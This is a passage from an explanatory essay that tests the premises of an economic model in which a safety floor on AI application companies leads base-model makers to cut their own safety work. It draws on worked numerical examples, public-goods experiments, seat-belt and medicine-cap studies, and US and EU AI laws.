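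### Premise 2: the specialist can replace the generalist's work

The model assumes that a unit of safety is the same whichever company adds it, so if the generalist leaves out 0.25, the specialist can put back exactly 0.25. Laufer's point in Fast Company Middle East about inherited weaknesses counts against this assumption. If a specialist can't easily find those weaknesses, it is hard to see how it could repair them.

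The specialist may not have to fix the model itself. If a model tends to lose details in long documents, a medical company can have a nurse check each summary against the original notes, so that fewer patients come to harm. The assumption requires only that the specialist can make the product safer in some other way, and that the regulator accepts this instead of a fix to the model.

There must be a limit to how far the specialist's safety work can replace the generalist's. Suppose the specialist can add only a certain amount of safety, however much it spends, because it cannot fix the remaining faults. The generalist then has to supply the rest of what the floor requires, or neither company can sell anything.

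| Most that the specialist can add | Harmful band | Largest possible loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.392 to 0.5 | 22 per cent |
| 0.26 | 0.439 to 0.5 | 12 per cent |
| 0.25 | None | None |

The specialist adds 0.25 without any rule. If it cannot add more than that, the generalist cannot leave work to it, and the effect disappears. But if the specialist could add at most 4 per cent more, about half of the harmful band would remain, so imperfect substitution weakens the result without overturning it.

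The assumption that the specialist learns the base model's safety level before it starts work matters more. If the specialist instead had to plan its safety work without knowing that level, under a floor of 0.4, it would expect the generalist to deliver the usual 0.25 and would plan to add 0.25 itself. If the generalist then secretly delivered nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and neither company could sell it. The generalist would therefore do best by delivering 0.25, and the product would stay at 0.5. The generalist can free ride only if the specialist notices the missing work in time to make up for it.

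In practice, a specialist can test the finished product before launch. It doesn't need to know which faults it inherited, only that the product falls short of the standard. Free riding therefore returns for any fault that shows up in tests. A floor doesn't cover faults that no test reveals, and buyers cannot pay extra for their absence, so the generalist has little reason to fix them with or without a law.

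#### When adaptation does damage

Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can never make the product less safe than the base model. In a footnote to the June 2025 version of their paper, they concede that fine-tuning a model for performance can degrade its safety, especially when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They cite two papers led by Xiangyu Qi, published in 2024 and 2025. In the earlier one, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning compromises safety even when users do not intend it to. Laufer and colleagues leave the question of how this affects their own result to later work.

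As a rough calculation, suppose that fine-tuning destroys half of the safety the generalist built in. Each unit of the generalist's work is then worth half as much, so without a rule it adds only 0.125, of which 0.0625 survives. The specialist still adds 0.25, which brings the product to 0.3125. The harmful band runs from about 0.281 to 0.3125, and the largest loss is 10 per cent instead of 25. Backfiring is less serious because the generalist was contributing less to begin with.

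The same damage weakens the case for regulating the generalist alone. In the original example, a floor of 0.4 on the generalist brought the finished product's safety to 0.65. If fine-tuning destroys half of the generalist's safety work, the product reaches only 0.45. A specialist that added almost nothing could sell a product well below the level the regulator had approved for the base model. Someone would have to test the finished product too, which is an argument for a floor on each company.

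### Premise 3: safety is one number, and the floor is binding

The model uses a single number for every kind of safety, but regulators will measure some kinds better than others. A law might limit toxic output, for which tests exist, without covering whether an AI system leaks private information.

The two-quality game can represent this. Performance in that game is a quality that customers pay for and the law doesn't regulate, so it can stand for the unmeasured kind of safety. In the earlier interfering case, with a cost interaction of 0.5, the product reaches 0.333 on both kinds without a rule. If the law sets a floor of 0.3 on the generalist's model for the measured kind only, the finished product rises to 0.467 on that kind and falls to 0.267 on the other.

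Measured safety has risen by 0.133 and unmeasured safety has fallen by 0.067, so people are worse off if a unit of unmeasured safety prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of measured safety. The rule in this example applies only to the generalist, and such a rule never backfires when safety is a single number. The paper's most reassuring result therefore depends on that assumption as much as its alarming one does. If the costs are complementary, the danger goes away, because work on measured safety makes unmeasured safety cheaper.

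Noisy measurement has a milder effect. A specialist that is unsure how its product will score will aim above the legal minimum to avoid falling short. The generalist can then count on that higher level, so a minimum of 0.35, which would be harmless with exact measurement, might have the same effect as a minimum of 0.4.

The result hardly depends on full enforcement, which sounds like the least realistic part of the premise. Suppose the specialist can sell a product that falls below the floor of 0.4 and risk a fine, while the generalist pays no fine. The specialist then considers the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

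If the generalist has done no safety work, the specialist earns 0.04 by complying. If it ignores the law and adds its usual 0.25, it earns 0.0625 minus the expected fine, so it complies if that fine is at least 0.0225. With a smaller fine, the generalist has to do a little of the work to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist. If the expected fine is 0.01, for example, the generalist has to add 0.05. The generalist then earns 0.1975, which is more than the 0.1875 it would earn by investing as usual, and the product's safety level ends up at 0.4.

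The generalist goes back to its usual investment only when the expected fine drops below about 0.0015, which is less than 1 per cent of what the specialist earned before the law. Very light enforcement is therefore enough for this floor to backfire.

### Premise 4: one generalist and one specialist

Real markets contain several model makers and thousands of companies that build on their models. Competition between generalists, competition between specialists and sharing one base model have quite different effects.

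#### Rival model makers

Competition between generalists is the most promising remedy. Laufer and colleagues do not model it, but they say it "could plausibly mitigate backfiring effects", since specialists would prefer a provider that had invested enough in safety.

The worked example gives some sense of how much competition it would take to stop the rule from backfiring. Under a floor of 0.4, the specialist accepts a profit of 0.04 because it would earn nothing by leaving. Suppose it could earn 0.1 by building on another company's model. To keep the specialist, the generalist would have to add about 0.08. That would leave the generalist with 0.193, which is more than its usual profit, so the rule would still backfire.

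Free riding would no longer be worthwhile if the alternative were worth more than about 0.117, a little over 60 per cent of the specialist's profit without the law. Near the top of the harmful band, under a floor of 0.49, the alternative would have to be worth about 0.182, or 97 per cent of that profit. Moderate competition therefore removes the worst cases of backfiring but leaves the mild ones.

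This assumes that a specialist can compare the safety of two base models before choosing and switch at little expense, and that the rival isn't cutting its own safety work for the same reason. If every generalist expects specialists to make up for missing safety work, the rival's model may be no safer. It is unclear which of these would happen.

#### Many products from one model

Sharing a base model makes the problem worse in most cases. Suppose a generalist serves several identical specialists and receives half of each one's revenue. The same floor applies to every specialist but not to the generalist.

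| Number of specialists | Safety without a rule | Harmful band | Largest possible loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25 per cent |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 2.75 | 1.60 to 2.75 | 42 per cent |
| 100 | 25.25 | 16.43 to 25.25 | 35 per cent |

A generalist with more customers does more safety work, so it has more to withdraw. But the percentage it withdraws eventually falls, because the specialists cannot afford to replace so much work and the generalist has to keep doing most of it.

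A larger market does protect against the harm from very low floors. A floor of 0.4 reduces safety when there is one specialist but has no effect when there are ten, because the generalist would never give up a safety level of 2.75 for so small a guarantee.

Separate national laws create a similar problem if the same base model serves several countries. In the earlier example with one regulated field and one unregulated field, the unregulated product lost the most safety. The two fields could just as well be two countries. Laufer and colleagues suggest studying several regulators at once, with companies choosing where to operate based on the rules, but they have not done so.

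#### A model in which weak floors do nothing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is the most direct challenge to the result. Its model has one model provider and at least two competing customers. A weak safety floor on the customers changes nobody's behaviour, while a strict floor never makes the provider do less on safety and can make it do more.

After the provider has invested and negotiated its fees, the customers do their own safety work and then decide how much to produce. Safety work means collecting training examples. Each example costs the same but reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before.

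These cost assumptions change how a customer responds to the base model. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount, 0.25, to whatever it receives, whereas a customer in *Market Incentives* brings its product up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is worth 100 of the customer's own examples. If the provider's work is worth 64, the customer adds 36, and if the provider's work is worth nothing, it adds 100. A legal floor of 80 has no effect, because the provider can already count on the customer to reach 100.

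The provider's examples count for less than the customer's because they are less relevant to the customer's task. The paper models this by raising the number of provider examples to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, the provider needs about 4,100 examples to do as much good as 64 of the customer's own. The customer can therefore replace the provider's work with much less effort than the provider needs to supply it. The opposite would be true if the product inherited flaws that the customer couldn't fix.

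The effect also depends on the fee. In the safety-only example, changing only the payment is enough to remove it. *Market Incentives* attributes the difference between the two papers to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

Suppose the specialist collects all the revenue. After seeing the base model, it agrees to pay the generalist half of what remains after paying for its own safety work. Without a rule, the generalist adds 0.25, the specialist adds 0.5, and the product reaches 0.75. The specialist has 0.5 left after costs, so the fee is 0.25 and the generalist's profit is 0.1875.

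With a weak floor of 0.7, the specialist would have to spend 0.49 to reach the floor if the generalist did nothing. That would leave 0.21 and a fee of only 0.105. The generalist would lose by free riding, so it does not change its behavior. The same is true of every other weak floor in this version, because the generalist pays half of the specialist's extra costs under this fee and none of them under a revenue share.

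In the earlier case, letting the companies bargain over the revenue share only narrowed the harmful band, because they fixed the share before the generalist invested. The generalist therefore could not earn a better share by investing more.

Which version is more realistic probably depends on the customer. A large company that negotiates its own contract can demand a discount for a model that will need a lot of work. A small company that pays a published price per token (the unit of text providers charge for) pays the same rate however much work the model needs. Its position looks more like a revenue share, and a rule on specialists would mostly cover small application companies.

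*Market Incentives* assumes that all customers are identical, that rules are fully enforced, and that no customer can use AI to drive its rivals out of the market. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, because the formula linking training data to accidents describes only smaller, more frequent errors. Its result shows that backfiring is not a general feature of AI supply chains, though it could still be common.

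#### Rival specialists

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition among the provider's specialist customers generally leads them to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because a customer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But having more competitors also reduces what each customer earns, and therefore how much safety work is worth doing. The provider may still do too little safety work, because it keeps only part of the benefit to its customers.

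*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a provider and competing customers but leaves out safety. It finds that fiercer price competition leads customers to use less data for fine-tuning, which can reduce the provider's profits, while fiercer quality competition always raises them. If customers cut safety training along with the rest of their fine-tuning, fiercer price competition would reduce the safety they produce voluntarily, making a given floor less likely to be weak. This link between the two papers is a guess, since neither combines price competition with a revenue share and a safety floor.

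#### Openly released models

A company that gives its AI model away doesn't fit the game well. If it receives no share of the revenue, the formulas imply that it invests nothing in safety, so it has no safety investment to withdraw. Such companies presumably have other reasons to make their models safe, such as attracting customers to a paid version, but the game doesn't include these reasons.

The timing of a rule also matters. Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East mentions Kimi K3, a model whose full weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026. A later rule on specialists cannot make those weights less safe. If the base model's safety is already fixed at 0.25, a floor of 0.4 leaves the finished product at 0.5. The rule could affect only the next model, whose maker would know about it in advance.

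An open model can also protect a specialist from a company that charges for access, because it gives the specialist an alternative. The calculation for rival model makers applies here too. But safeguards in open models are easier to damage through fine-tuning.

No one has examined how a weak safety floor would work in a market with both open and closed models. Research on openness has mostly addressed other questions. In their March 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues describe a model by Fasheng Xu and others, in which specialists compete and enter the market over time. The backfiring effect in that model comes from openness itself rather than from a safety floor.

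### Premise 5: only revenue disciplines the generalist

A generalist that stopped working on safety might expect lawsuits, bad publicity and angry customers. The model includes these only through lower revenue. Whether adding them separately would prevent free riding depends on what the generalist is held responsible for.

Suppose each unit of safety saves the generalist 0.25 in compensation, half the revenue it earns from that unit. The law could base this compensation on accidents with the finished product, whoever was at fault, or it could make the generalist pay only for the shortcomings of its own model.

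| What the generalist is liable for | Safety without a floor | Harmful band | Largest possible loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25 per cent |
| Accidents with the finished product | 0.625 | 0.438 to 0.625 | 30 per cent |
| Shortcomings of its own model | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 20 per cent |

Without a floor, both kinds of liability raise safety from 0.5 to 0.625. But liability for the finished product widens the range of floors that reduce safety. The generalist does more safety work under this liability, so it has more to withdraw, and the specialist's safety work reduces the compensation the generalist owes as much as the generalist's own work would. Making the generalist liable for its own model works better, because the specialist cannot reduce that liability by making the product safer. Even when the generalist free rides, it still does some safety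 work to limit its liability.

Reputation follows the same pattern. The model's maker loses little if a hospital blames the software company for a bad summary. But if the public judges the maker by every product built on its model, the maker benefits from whatever the specialists do to prevent accidents and can leave more of the work to them. Reputation protects against free riding only if people can trace a failure to the base model.

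There is little formal work on this question. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* has an appendix that makes the provider liable for accidents, with much the same results as the main model, where weak floors are harmless even without liability. Laufer and colleagues mention an older study by Viscusi and Moore, in which product liability does not necessarily hold back innovation. That study has only one firm, which therefore cannot pass the work to another. The table supports Laufer's warning against using the backfiring model to choose between legal instruments, since two liability rules that look equally good without a floor differ when a floor is added.

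#### Dealing with each other again

*Market Incentives* and Laufer and colleagues' model both include only a single round, so neither covers companies that work together on one product after another. In the safety-only example, such companies might agree to add 0.5 each to every product and to go back to 0.25 permanently if either fell short.

The specialist would be tempted to add only 0.25 to one product and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, but it would then earn only 0.1875 on each later product. Keeping the agreement pays if the specialist values profit from the next product at least half as much as profit from the current one. The generalist isn't tempted to break the agreement, because it moves first and the specialist would respond at once. Companies with a reasonably long relationship could therefore reach a safety level of 1 without any law.

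A floor of 0.4 on the specialist would make this agreement easier to keep. If the agreement broke down, the specialist would earn only 0.04 per product instead of 0.1875, so it would keep to the agreement even if it valued the next product's profit only a quarter as much as the current one's. The rule that makes the product less safe in a single round would then support a product with a safety level of 1.

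A floor of 0.6 could make products less safe when the game is repeated. It is strong in the single-round game but weak in the repeated one, where the companies were reaching 1 without it. The generalist could earn 0.297 per product by free riding on the law, more than the 0.25 it earns by cooperating. It would either demand that the specialist take over more of the work or abandon the agreement. If it abandoned the agreement, safety would fall from 1 to 0.6. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, so these figures show only what could happen. No one has yet worked out which outcome to expect when an AI company and its customers deal with each other for years under a safety floor.

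## Has anything like this been observed?

Nobody appears to have measured a model maker cutting its safety work because a law bound its customers. Laufer and colleagues support their claim only with proofs and simulations. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games in which one person pays into a shared fund before another does. Studies of seat belts and medicine bottles are better known, but they concern different people changing their behaviour for different reasons.

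### Paying first and paying second

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian published a model of two people paying for a public good, meaning something that both enjoy whoever pays for it. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, write each person's payoff in that model as

Payoff = w − g + f(G)

Here w is the money a person starts with, g is what they contribute, G is the total from both people, and f(G) is what that total is worth to the person. Each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before, so a person acting alone would stop at the *stand-alone contribution* ĝ, where another unit of money would buy less than a unit of benefit.

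Suppose the first person has already given g₁. The second person tops up the total to ĝ, or gives nothing if the total is already there:

Second person's contribution = max(ĝ − g₁, 0)

The first person can predict that any gift smaller than the second person's ĝ will only replace money the second person would have paid. If the two value the good about equally, the first person does best by giving nothing. Varian showed that total contributions are never larger when people contribute in turn than when they contribute at the same time.

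Without a floor, the specialist in the AI model adds 0.25 whatever it receives, unlike Varian's second person. With a floor of θ, it adds max(θ − β₀, 0.25) if it can afford to comply. That is nearly Varian's formula, with the legal minimum replacing the amount the second person wants. Experiments on Varian's game can therefore test one step of the backfiring argument, that people who move first exploit a partner who will make up the shortfall.

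### What first movers did in the laboratory

Gächter and colleagues ran the game with 192 people at the University of Nottingham. Each pair had one high-value and one low-value player, and each player had 17 tokens. Each token a player kept was worth 50 points. Each token in the shared account earned points for both players, but fewer as the account grew. The high-value player's stand-alone contribution was 15 tokens, because the fifteenth token was worth 55 points to that player and the sixteenth only 45. The low-value player's stand-alone contribution was 6.

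Participants played 15 rounds, with a random partner each time. In some sessions both players chose at the same time, and in others one moved first. When the high-value player moves first, the low-value player's six tokens work like a weak floor, guaranteeing a total that is lower than the pair would otherwise reach.

| | Predicted | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens, both choose at once | 15 | 14.3 |
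| Total tokens, high-value player first | 6 | 10.2 |
| High-value player's tokens, both choose at once | 15 | 10.5 |
| High-value player's tokens, moving first | 0 | 7.7 |
| High-value player's points, both choose at once | 1150 | 1289 |
| High-value player's points, moving first | 1340 | 1203 |

The total fell by 29 per cent, about half the drop Varian predicted. High-value players gave roughly a quarter less when they moved first, instead of cutting their contribution to nothing. Individual players differed widely. In the last five rounds, three of the sixteen high-value first movers gave nothing, while three others averaged 15 tokens or more.

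When the low-value player moved first, theory predicted no loss, because the high-value partner would still bring the total to 15. The observed total was 13.3, not significantly different from 14.3. So the order of moves did harm only when the second player's fallback was low. This is similar to the AI model, in which a floor on the specialist does harm only if the floor is weak.

Moving first also wasn't profitable, although it was predicted to be. Gächter and colleagues attribute this to punishment by some second movers, who gave less than would have earned them the most and so reduced both players' earnings. This happened in 49 per cent of games in which the low-value player moved first and 9 per cent of those in which the high-value player did. About two thirds of these punishments followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer. As players gained experience, they punished more,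 and fewer second movers gave more than they needed to.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) made the two players almost alike: acting alone, one would contribute 9 and the other 8. Over 14 rounds, the total contribution averaged 8.55 when players chose at the same time and 7.15 when they took turns. In the last five rounds, the averages were closer, at 7.16 and 6.55. Only 17 per cent of the late turn-taking games ended exactly as theory predicted, with the first player giving nothing and the second giving 8.

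Andreoni and colleagues then changed one rule so that only the larger of the two contributions counted, instead of their sum. Sharing the work became pointless, since the smaller contribution was wasted. Under the new rule, 61 per cent of the late games ended at the selfish prediction, and 10 of the 21 first movers gave nothing in any of the last five rounds.

Which version resembles AI safety more closely depends on the safeguard. Laufer and colleagues assume that the two companies' safety work adds together. But if a nurse has to check every summary of a doctor's notes, some of the model maker's work on accuracy may add little to the patient's safety. In such cases the second version is the closer match, and its first movers behaved much more selfishly than those in the first.

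### Would a specialist punish a model maker?

Punishment is the main reason to expect less free riding than theory predicts, but a legal floor makes punishment harder. A second mover in the laboratory could punish by contributing less, but a specialist that did so would be breaking the law. The specialist can punish only by refusing to sell the product, and it would then lose everything it would have earned.

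That choice resembles the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Andreoni and colleagues report that the most common offer is half, and that people are likely to reject offers below 30 per cent. This holds for sums from $1 to $100, although players are less likely to reject unequal offers when the stakes are high and they play repeatedly.

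In the safety-only example with a floor of 0.4, a generalist that does no safety work leaves the specialist with 0.04 of a combined profit of 0.24, or 17 per cent. A specialist with the attitudes of an ordinary laboratory participant might well refuse. But the generalist could raise the specialist's share to 30 per cent by contributing only about 0.06 of safety itself. It would then earn 0.196, still more than the 0.1875 it earns without the law, and the product's safety would still be 0.4. Free riding stops paying only if specialists insist on more than about 38 per cent of the combined profit.

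If the product also earns money from performance, as in the main worked example, the specialist gets 37 per cent of the combined profit even when the generalist does no safety work. The kind of resentment usually seen in laboratory experiments would then probably not stop the rule from backfiring. Companies may also be less willing than students to give up money out of anger, though no experiment described here tested that.

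Another finding suggests that free riding may be rarer outside the standard game, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players decide when to contribute. Players tended to delay, avoiding the harmful order in which someone who values the good highly commits early to a small amount. A generalist has to move first, because a specialist cannot adapt a model that doesn't exist yet.

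The other finding is theoretical and comes from *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011), which covers contributors who do not know how much the others value the good. Early contributors are cautious about free riding because others may not make up the difference, and contributing in turn can raise the expected total. A clear, enforced floor removes much of that caution, because the generalist can read the minimum in the law instead of guessing how much safety the specialist wants.

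### Drivers, parents and rivals

Several other effects can also make a safety rule disappointing. They differ in who responds to the rule.

| Effect | Whom the rule binds | Who changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Backfiring in the AI model | The company that sells the product | Its supplier |
| Peltzman effect | Car makers, or drivers who must wear belts | Drivers, who take more risks |
| Lulling effect | Makers of medicines | Parents, who take less care |
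| Minimum quality standards | Every seller in a market | Rival sellers |

#### The Peltzman effect

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drive more recklessly when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Engineering studies had implied that highway deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the safety devices that US law required. In Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that he asked a research assistant to estimate the death rate without the regulation, and the assistant could find no benefit from it. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled almost all of the expected benefit, because the devices saved some car occupants but riskier driving led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

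Later researchers mostly found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct protection appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the US road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers compensate by taking more risks.

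The most thorough re-examination, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and extended the data from 1997 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belts made drivers reckless, did not rise in most versions of the analysis. However, in three of four versions that gave populous states more weight, those deaths did rise after states moved from a weaker belt law to a stronger one.

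Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think that much other work on car safety cannot settle the question. Researchers who rely on police accident reports see only the trips that ended in a crash, so they cannot tell whether a device changed how often people crash. Statewide data avoid this problem, but researchers can answer fewer questions with them. Maheshri and Winston also cite a 2006 study they wrote with a third author, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

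A complete Peltzman effect would leave safety where it started, so a rule backfires only if the offsetting response is larger than the initial gain. Under a floor of 0.4, the generalist's cut in safety work equals 167 per cent of the specialist's increase. The seat belt studies suggest that so large a response is unusual among drivers. But a driver who takes more risks also bears some of the danger, while a generalist that cuts its safety work bears only its share of the lost revenue.

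AI products could have their own Peltzman effect if doctors read summaries less carefully once they believed the software was safe. This would be in addition to anything the model maker did.

#### The lulling effect

From 1972, US rules required child-resistant caps on aspirin and certain other medicines. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), W. Kip Viscusi found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with these caps. This seemed to be partly because parents became less careful, for example by leaving the caps off. Poisonings from related products without child-resistant caps went up. Viscusi called this a lulling effect.

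Government figures look much better for the caps. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, poison control centres' reports of young children swallowing aspirin or its substitutes fell by 65 per cent after the packaging law. Deaths among children under five fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), a press release from the CPSC, the US product safety regulator, credits the caps on aspirin and prescription medicines with saving perhaps 700 children's lives.

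These figures need not contradict Viscusi's. If poisonings were already declining, they could have kept falling for years without the caps speeding up the decline, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the caps' effect from the existing trend. For products outside the rules, the CDC reports that emergency visits by young children rose only from 3.2 to 3.3 per thousand, which is hard to reconcile with widespread carelessness. But that category is much broader than the related medicines in Viscusi's study, so a rise in one part of it could easily be undetectable in the total.

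Viscusi's most relevant finding for AI is that products the rule did not cover became less safe. The earlier example, in which only one of two specialists faced a floor, showed the same pattern, although there a supplier rather than parents caused the harm.

#### Minimum quality standards

In a 1991 model by the economist Uri Ronnen, two competing firms avoid a price war by selling products of different quality. A minimum standard forces the worse firm to improve, and the better firm, which already exceeds the standard, then improves too so that the products stay different. The result depends on how firms compete. Tommaso Valletti showed in 2000 that a mild standard lowers total welfare if the rivals choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge.

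Neither model has a supplier that can leave work to its customer, so neither confirms nor refutes backfiring. They are more useful for showing a limitation of Laufer and colleagues' model, which leaves out competition between generalists. Rival generalists might respond to a rule by trying to outdo each other.

### When buyers police their suppliers

Laufer's comparison with restaurants that must inspect every ingredient suggests looking at food. British food law is a real example, but its effect was the opposite of the model's, since a duty on the final seller led to more scrutiny of suppliers. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shop accused of selling unsafe food can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Supermarkets responded by checking their suppliers more closely, and in 1998 their trade association, the British Retail Consortium,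 published a common standard for auditing them.

This is evidence of more inspection, which is easier to document than safer food. The increase also depended on two conditions that may be absent in AI. First, the legal defence rewarded shops for checking how a supplier worked, while a floor in the AI model rewards the specialist only for the safety of the finished product. Second, a supermarket chain can usually drop a small supplier, but a small software company has little power over a large model maker.

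The opposite response, in which a supplier takes less care because the law binds its customer, would be hard to spot in the customer's compliance records. There seems to be no clear field evidence of it for food, medicines, car parts or AI.

### What data would show it in AI

The effect would be easier to detect in the base model than in the finished product. In the safety-only example, a floor of 0.49 lowers the finished product's safety by only 2 per cent, which no realistic test would detect, but the generalist stops doing any safety work. Researchers could run the same safety tests on successive versions of a base model, as specialists receive it, before and after a government announces a rule.

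A fall in those scores would establish free riding but not backfiring, because a strong floor can cause free riding without making finished products less safe. To establish backfiring, researchers would also need scores for finished products and an estimate of what both sets of scores would have been without the rule.

That estimate is the difficult part, because one base model serves many fields and countries at once, which leaves no unaffected group of customers to compare. But model makers have different mixes of customers. If a rule on medical software causes free riding, a company that earns much of its revenue from medical customers should cut back more than one that earns little, and a company with no medical customers should not respond at all. This comparison would still work if better tools raised everyone's scores, as long as they helped all the companies about equally.

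Laufer and colleagues mention several repositories of AI incidents, but these would be a poor measure of safety because they record failures without the far larger number of uses in which nothing happened. Maheshri and Winston find the same weakness in police accident reports. A rise in reported incidents could result from less safe models, more users or better reporting.

A laboratory test would be much cheaper. None of the experiments on Varian's game included a legal minimum, but adding one would be simple. Researchers could pay pairs of players according to the profit formulas in the safety-only example, with no minimum in some sessions and a minimum of 0.4 for the second player in others. The theory predicts that the minimum will reduce the first player's contribution from 0.25 to zero. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, first movers made only about a quarter of the predicted cut.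 Aquarter of the predicted cut here would leave the product's safety at about 0.44. That is lower than without the minimum, but only because the second player would have no reason to make up the difference.

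## Which real AI laws resemble the dangerous case

A law fits the dangerous case if it sets a minimum safety level for the finished product, makes the specialist wholly or mainly responsible for meeting it, and sets that minimum slightly below the level the product would have reached without the law. Few AI laws meet even the first condition. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that "the model is not a measure of any existing law". Comparing laws with the model can therefore show which ones are structured in a way that could backfire, but not whether any has made a product less safe.

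Laufer suggests asking who any proposal targets and how other companies will respond. The model gives reason to also ask whether the proposal requires a level of safety or a procedure, and whether companies would have met that requirement without the law.

The questions apply only when the generalist and the specialist are different companies. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so it is both for that product, and under a rule on the finished product it can't leave the safety work to another company.

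### Why a duty to publish is not a safety floor

Most of the laws discussed below require companies to write, publish or report something. Suppose a law makes the specialist in the safety-only example publish a report that costs it 0.02 and has no other effect. The specialist still adds 0.25, because the report changes neither the cost of safety work nor the revenue from it. The generalist can't count on the specialist to make up for missing work, so it adds its usual 0.25. The product's safety stays at 0.5 and the specialist is 0.02 poorer, so a law like this can waste money but can't make the product less safe.

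Other procedures do make products safer, such as having a person check the output. If the law requires the specialist to add at least 0.4 of safety itself, however safe the base model is, every improvement the generalist makes still reaches the customer. The generalist therefore keeps adding 0.25, and the product reaches 0.65. A floor of 0.4 on the product would have left it at 0.4, because the specialist could have counted the generalist's work toward the floor.

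This depends on the two companies' work adding together. Where it overlaps, as when a nurse checks every summary, the generalist may respond by doing less.

A disclosure law can also change what customers pay for safety, which can turn an existing floor into a weak one. If published test results raised the value of a unit of safety from 1 to 1.2, the product's safety would reach 0.6 without any floor, and the harmful band would move from 0.375–0.5 to 0.45–0.6. A floor of 0.4 on the specialist would become harmless, but a floor of 0.55 would go from making the product safer to making it less safe.

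### Laws that bind model makers

Three US states have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, on safety frameworks and audits, start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models everywhere.

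All three laws apply to generalists. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. It does not cover a small company that makes medical software.

The Illinois text sets no minimum safety level. A large developer must write a framework that explains how it decides when a model's abilities are dangerous and what it does about them, and must then comply with that framework. The developer chooses the thresholds, so the law in effect holds it to a minimum it set itself. It can lower that minimum as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A generalist could still free ride, but it would leave a public record, which is the kind of evidence researchers now lack.

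Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe enough. California and New York require no audit. Legislators in both states considered compulsory outside checks and then removed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine sets of rules and commitments up to June 2026.

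The companies would largely have done all this anyway. CSIS finds that more demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, for example, would have bound computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. But companies do not always do what their published plans suggest. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that required developers to carry out such tests might therefore change their behaviour.

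The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which CSIS describes as having two tiers of duties. Providers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must supply technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, this chapter has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

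A requirement to reduce risks is closer to a minimum safety level than a requirement to publish a plan, but the Act does not state how much a provider must reduce them. The Commission has not yet asked for formal technical standards for these models and relies on a voluntary code of practice instead. A requirement to report incidents is even further from a minimum safety level. The Institute for Law & AI values incident reports because they help regulators enforce the rest of the law, which is a good reason to require them, but they do not make any particular model safer.

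The lower European threshold matters for specialists because it covers more of the models they might build on. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Newer models have probably enlarged the first group. Even so, a specialist that builds on a smaller model may have a supplier that the state laws do not cover.

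### Laws that bind companies further downstream

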